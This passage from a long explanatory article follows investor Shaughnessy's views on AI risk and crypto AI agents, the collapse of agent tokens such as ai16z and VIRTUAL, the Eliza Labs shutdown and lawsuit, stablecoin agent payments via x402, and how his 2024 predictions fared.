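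Shaughnessy told McCormick he had changed his mind on "a bunch of things" but still worried about excessive caution. "There's a level of restriction where you just get nothing," he said, and he raised the concern again in 2026. He thought rules against apparently harmful uses could also stop people from building something very beneficial. Looking at McCormick's chart of possible policies, he said the half that involved slowing AI down seemed "just out of the question". McCormick broadly agreed, because of the race between companies and between countries.

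Shaughnessy placed himself in neither camp, however, and said that the race with China made him uncomfortable. He feared that it could end in war and that governments could overreact with regulation that "demolishes creativity". When McCormick suggested that employees of leading AI companies might put the chance of a catastrophe within a decade at about 20%, Shaughnessy said he had heard much the same at an Anthropic social event, but he gave no estimate of his own.

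He did find some reassurance in the thousands of people at these companies who "don't want to die". But that motive doesn't give them the means to be careful, and McCormick had just estimated that the world spends less than a hundredth as much on reducing the risks of AI as on making it more capable.

McCormick also questioned the case for spreading AI widely, which Shaughnessy had been making since May 2024. He agreed that a single owner of superintelligence would be frightening, but thought giving everyone a dangerous model could be chaotic. He hoped for a stable balance among perhaps five or ten developers. Walters had told Shaughnessy in January that having many competing models would be safer because no agent could become much stronger than the rest. Such competition is a reasonable defence against one AI dominating the others, but it is much less useful against a biological weapon,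 because a single attacker may need to succeed only once.

Shaughnessy did not tell McCormick how much money an unsupervised agent should control. His closest remark was about his own firm, where colleagues had built agents to help review investments. He thought building them sharpened people's critical thinking, but said nobody on the investment committee would take a research report seriously if someone had simply asked an AI to write it.

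## What became of the agent economy and of his views

Agent tokens were already falling when Delphi released Shaughnessy's interview with Jansen Teng on 10 January 2025. In the week to 13 January, the ai16z token halved from $2.26 to $1.10 and the combined value of agent tokens fell to $12.55 billion, according to The Block's *AI agent tokens reel from a steep market correction* (2025). Bitcoin moved sideways that week, so the selling was specific to agent tokens. At about the same time, Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout* put their combined value at $11.3 billion. Blockworks still told readers to expect agents to keep dominating 2025, and cited a bull case of $250 billion for the sector.

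The sector did not come close to that. ForkLog, a crypto news site, reported that the value of the wider group of all AI tokens fell from a record $69.9 billion in December 2024 to $16.8 billion a year later. The best-known agent tokens did even worse.

The peak prices below come from CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price*, *Virtuals Protocol price* and *ai16z price*. The later prices are snapshots from CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* page, its VIRTUAL page and its *Top AI Agents Coins by Market Cap*.

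| Token | Peak price | Later price | Fall | Later market capitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | $1.36 (17 November 2024) | 1.4 cents (second half of 2026) | 99% | $14 million |
| VIRTUAL | $5.07 (2 January 2025) | 26 cents (second half of 2026) | 95% | $171 million |
| ai16z, after the swap to ELIZAOS | $2.48 (2 January 2025) | 0.4 cents (about mid-2026) | 99.8% | $5.5 million |

The last row needs converting because the project replaced each ai16z token with six of a new token, ELIZAOS. At $0.00073 each, six ELIZAOS were worth less than half a cent.

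The VIRTUAL figure comes from a week in which the whole crypto market lost about a fifth of its value. CoinGecko listed VIRTUAL at 67 cents around the middle of the year, still 87% below its peak.

That list put all 615 tokens in the agent category at $2.78 billion, 84% less than Bankless' total near the height of the boom. The true fall was probably larger, because the list's biggest token, at $553 million, belonged to the alliance around Fetch.ai, a project much older than the boom.

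A few AI tokens did well. The token of Venice, which sells private access to AI models, fell to a low of £0.70 on 1 December 2025. Revolut's *Venice Token Price* records a high of £19.84 on 9 September 2026, a 28-fold rise.

### What a buyer of ai16z owned

In December 2024, ai16z had a market capitalisation of about $800 million while its fund managed $21 million, according to Decentralised.co's *From Mixing Music to Teaching Computers to Trade*. The token was therefore valued at about 38 times the fund's assets. If the fund had earned 20% a year and paid nothing out, it would have needed 20 years to reach $800 million.

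Buyers paid part of the difference for access, since anyone holding enough tokens could pitch ideas to AI Marc, the fund's agent. They were also betting on Eliza, the free framework, which by then had more than 140 contributors and a core team of eight, and many expected someone else to pay more for their tokens.

A price far above a fund's assets can be reasonable. Shares in a successful software company cost much more than its computers and cash because owning the company gives shareholders a claim on its future profits. The ai16z token would have deserved a similar premium if its holders had owned Eliza and Eliza had made money.

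Neither condition held. In April 2026, Shaw Walters announced that Eliza Labs, the company behind the framework, was closing. According to its community log (ElizaOS, 2026), he blamed a deteriorating market, a treasury heading towards zero and missed revenue targets. That same week, community members complained that work on the software had become disconnected from the token's value.

Also in April, Burwick Law filed a class action against Walters, Eliza Labs and others in a federal court in New York. The suit alleged that they had marketed the fund as run by an independent AI agent when Walters and other insiders controlled it. It also accused them of diluting holders in the swap to ELIZAOS. The swap increased the token supply tenfold but gave holders only six new tokens for each old one, so together they could receive at most 60% of the new supply.

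Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project couldn't afford to fight it. He settled by handing over the remaining treasury, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. In August he declared the token "dead" and said the foundation was winding down, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). He said he would keep developing the open-source software himself, "since I own the IP".

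That last remark shows that the buyers, who had valued the project at billions of dollars, had no claim on the code or the rights to it. The code survived, and its author kept the rights. Pagoulatos, Macedo and colleagues had discussed the general problem on *Hivemind*, Delphi's panel podcast, under the heading "Crypto's Token vs Equity Problem". When a project has both a company and a token, the founders can keep whatever is valuable in the company.

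### Agents pay in digital dollars

Agents were still in use after prices fell. By 2026, programs built on language models were swapping tokens, lending money and paying for services without a person approving each transaction, although most worked within preset spending limits. Wu (2026) finds most of this activity on Ethereum and the cheaper networks built on top of it, in *Where AI meets blockchain*, an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The agents pay mainly in stablecoins, above all USDC, which is worth a dollar.

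They do so because an agent needs to know what a price is worth. If an agent had charged one VIRTUAL for a task, it would have earned $5.07 at the token's peak and 26 cents at the later price, while the company supplying its language model still expected payment in dollars.

Agents can make purchases through the payment standard x402 without any agent token. Coinbase introduced it in 2025 and named it after "402 Payment Required", an error code that the designers of the web reserved decades ago and hardly anyone used. When an agent requests data from a server, the server replies with the code, a price and a payment address. The agent's software signs a stablecoin payment and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server then checks the payment and sends the data. The agent needs no account, password or monthly subscription, so a purchase can be as small as a fraction of a cent.

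CoinGecko's *AI Agent Hub* sells the company's market data to agents this way, one request at a time. An agent can therefore pay to look up the price of VIRTUAL without owning the token.

Virtuals itself is an exception. According to CoinGecko, creating an agent there costs 100 VIRTUAL, users pay for agents' services in the token, and the platform spends its revenue buying and destroying VIRTUAL. In principle this ties the token's value to the agents' work. But any reduction was too small to show in the rounded total supply, which still stood at the original one billion.

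The Bitcoin Policy Institute tested 36 language models on 9,000 hypothetical decisions about money. Wu reports that the models chose stablecoins for payments 53% of the time and bitcoin for long-term savings 79% of the time. The institute exists to promote bitcoin, and a model's answer in a hypothetical scenario is a weak guide to what developers will build. The payments result does, however, match what agents were already doing.

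Agents' earnings are much harder to establish. Wu writes that the data needed to assess the sector "barely exists", and that the amount of agent activity still needs to be measured independently. Projects' own figures can be badly misleading. io.net, a network that rents out computing power, listed 327,000 registered devices, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 were active on a typical day. Some of the rest were fakes from a 2024 attack.

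### The predictions of October 2024

Shaughnessy's prediction that 99% of AI influencers would die is **undecided**, though the evidence favors it. The hundredth-largest token on CoinGecko's agent list was worth about $1 million, and the 515 below it were each worth less. One survivor was aixbt, an agent that comments on crypto markets. Its token held up best among the leaders in the first crash and was worth $23 million in mid-2026. Luna's token was not in the top 100, although CoinGecko may list it in another category, as it does GOAT. But an agent can keep posting after its token collapses, and nobody seems to have counted how many stopped.

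He also expected many more experiments with agents, and he was right. According to Decentralised.co, thousands of agents were active on social media by December 2024, and the payment systems of 2026 serve agents that do far more than post. The prediction was fairly safe because the software was free and the models were improving.

His prediction that agents would run the economies of games is **undecided**. He set no date, and nothing in the record shows a large game handing its economy to agents. The early examples had not grown into big businesses by mid-2026. The token of AI Arena, a game in which players train AI fighters, was then worth about $2 million. Crypto games could attract money without agents. Cambria had just finished a season with a $1.5 million prize pool when its founder appeared on The Delphi Podcast in May 2025, and its appeal was that players put their own money at risk.

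The prediction about betting markets came true in its simplest form. Two weeks after Shaughnessy's thread, David Minarsch presented live examples of agents taking part in such markets at Devcon, an Ethereum conference (Minarsch, 2024, *AI Agents x Prediction Markets*). Minarsch helped build Olas, whose business was agents, so he had every reason to show them at their best. It is still unclear whether agents can make a market work on an obscure question that few people would bet on, which was the more valuable part of the idea.

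A 2025 experiment contradicted his claim that this kind of work could not happen at conventional AI labs. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose stock, set prices, dealt with suppliers and answered customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Staff talked Claude into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost.

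Anthropic, a conventional lab, gave an agent a budget and a business without using a blockchain, then published the embarrassing results. A narrower version of Shaughnessy's claim still holds, because Anthropic chose the setting, most of the customers were its own employees, and nobody could trade a token on the outcome.

### From agents to the models behind them

Shaughnessy's choice of guests changed soon after prices fell. According to Delphi Digital's episode list, he interviewed Walters and Teng in early January 2025 and then interviewed no founder of an agent project through mid-June. His spring guests worked on producing and running AI models outside the big companies. Ben Fielding of Gensyn was building a network for distributed training. Travis Good of Ambient wanted miners to secure a blockchain by running one large AI model and proving they had run it.

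In April he spoke to Sam Lehman, an investor at Symbolic Capital, about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. The method suits scattered computers better than ordinary training does, because much of the work is making the attempts, and each computer can do that by itself and send back only the results. Ordinary training requires machines to keep exchanging large updates to the model, which is slow over the internet.

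These guests fit the argument about ownership he had made in May 2024, before the boom. Tokens also remained central. In May 2025 he interviewed the founders of Taofu, a launchpad where groups building AI services could raise money by selling their future token rewards.

Delphi then widened its interest beyond crypto. In July 2025 it launched Delphi Intelligence, a free research service covering robotics, video models, AI browsers and other topics. Introducing it on The Delphi Podcast, Shaughnessy called it one of the most exciting things the firm had done in AI. He also asked whether Delphi should "just buy the mag 7, OpenAI, Anthropic and call it a day" (the "Mag 7" are the seven largest American technology companies). He compared this to holding Bitcoin and the other big cryptocurrencies instead of hundreds of small ones.

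José Macedo connected AI and crypto differently. He saw AI as a bet on abundance and crypto as a hedge against what might go wrong, such as governments devaluing their currencies or AI making inequality worse. An investor would hold both, like shares and gold. This view doesn't require an economy in which agents need crypto to do business, since the hedge would work just as well if agents never used crypto.

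At about the same time, three of Shaughnessy's partners went on another podcast, Limitless, and described the firm's turn to AI. Anil Lulla credited Shaughnessy with being early to the trend and said others at the firm had then become obsessed too. Macedo came to AI later, convinced by *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted very rapid progress.

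Macedo thought Delphi had an edge in projects combining crypto with AI but not yet in AI as a whole, where it was "paying tuition". While continuing its crypto work, the firm was making a few AI investments and backing young fund managers in order to learn, and it hoped to have an edge in 12 to 24 months.

Agent tokens did not come up in the launch episode, but that is poor evidence that Shaughnessy had changed his mind about them. He had already been sceptical of most agents at the height of the excitement, and an investor can lose interest in a market without deciding he was wrong about it.

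### Tokens for open-source AI

By June 2026 he was arguing that crypto could help fund open-source AI. He discussed this on Unchained, Laura Shin's crypto podcast, along with why open-source AI was gaining ground. Crypto prices had just crashed, and some people blamed the AI boom. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, while some investors feared that the big AI companies' revenue might never cover their costs, even though people loved their products.

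If those companies have to raise prices or restrict what their models may do, as Shaughnessy had long worried they would, a cheap open model becomes more attractive. But someone must pay to train it, and a developer who gives a model away can't charge for copies. A project could use tokens to pay the people who supply computers, as he argued in May 2024, and it could also sell some tokens for cash.

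The technical side of this looked much better than it had in 2024. In early 2026 more than 70 independent operators together trained Covenant-72B, which Wu calls the largest decentralised effort of its kind. On standard tests, it matched open models already in commercial use. It had 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about as many as the Llama model behind Truth Terminal but far fewer than the largest models of 2026.

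The finances were less convincing. Bittensor, a crypto network that rewards AI work with its own token, had $43 million in revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Yet for every dollar that Chutes, its leading sub-network, earned from customers, computer owners received tokens worth $20 to $40, which they could turn into cash only if somebody else wanted to buy them. Wu points out that the big cloud companies also subsidised their early growth. Bittensor halved its daily rewards in December 2025, which will narrow the gap between rewards and revenue but also gives computer owners less reason to stay.

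Token funding can work while buyers believe in the project, and for a time it paid for Eliza. Giving the token lasting value is harder, as ai16z's holders found. Venice has a partial answer, because it charges for running models and not for the models themselves. Walters, who had tried to solve the problem in public for almost two years, reached the opposite conclusion to Shaughnessy's. "I am never letting a token come close to Eliza again," he wrote two months after the Unchained interview.
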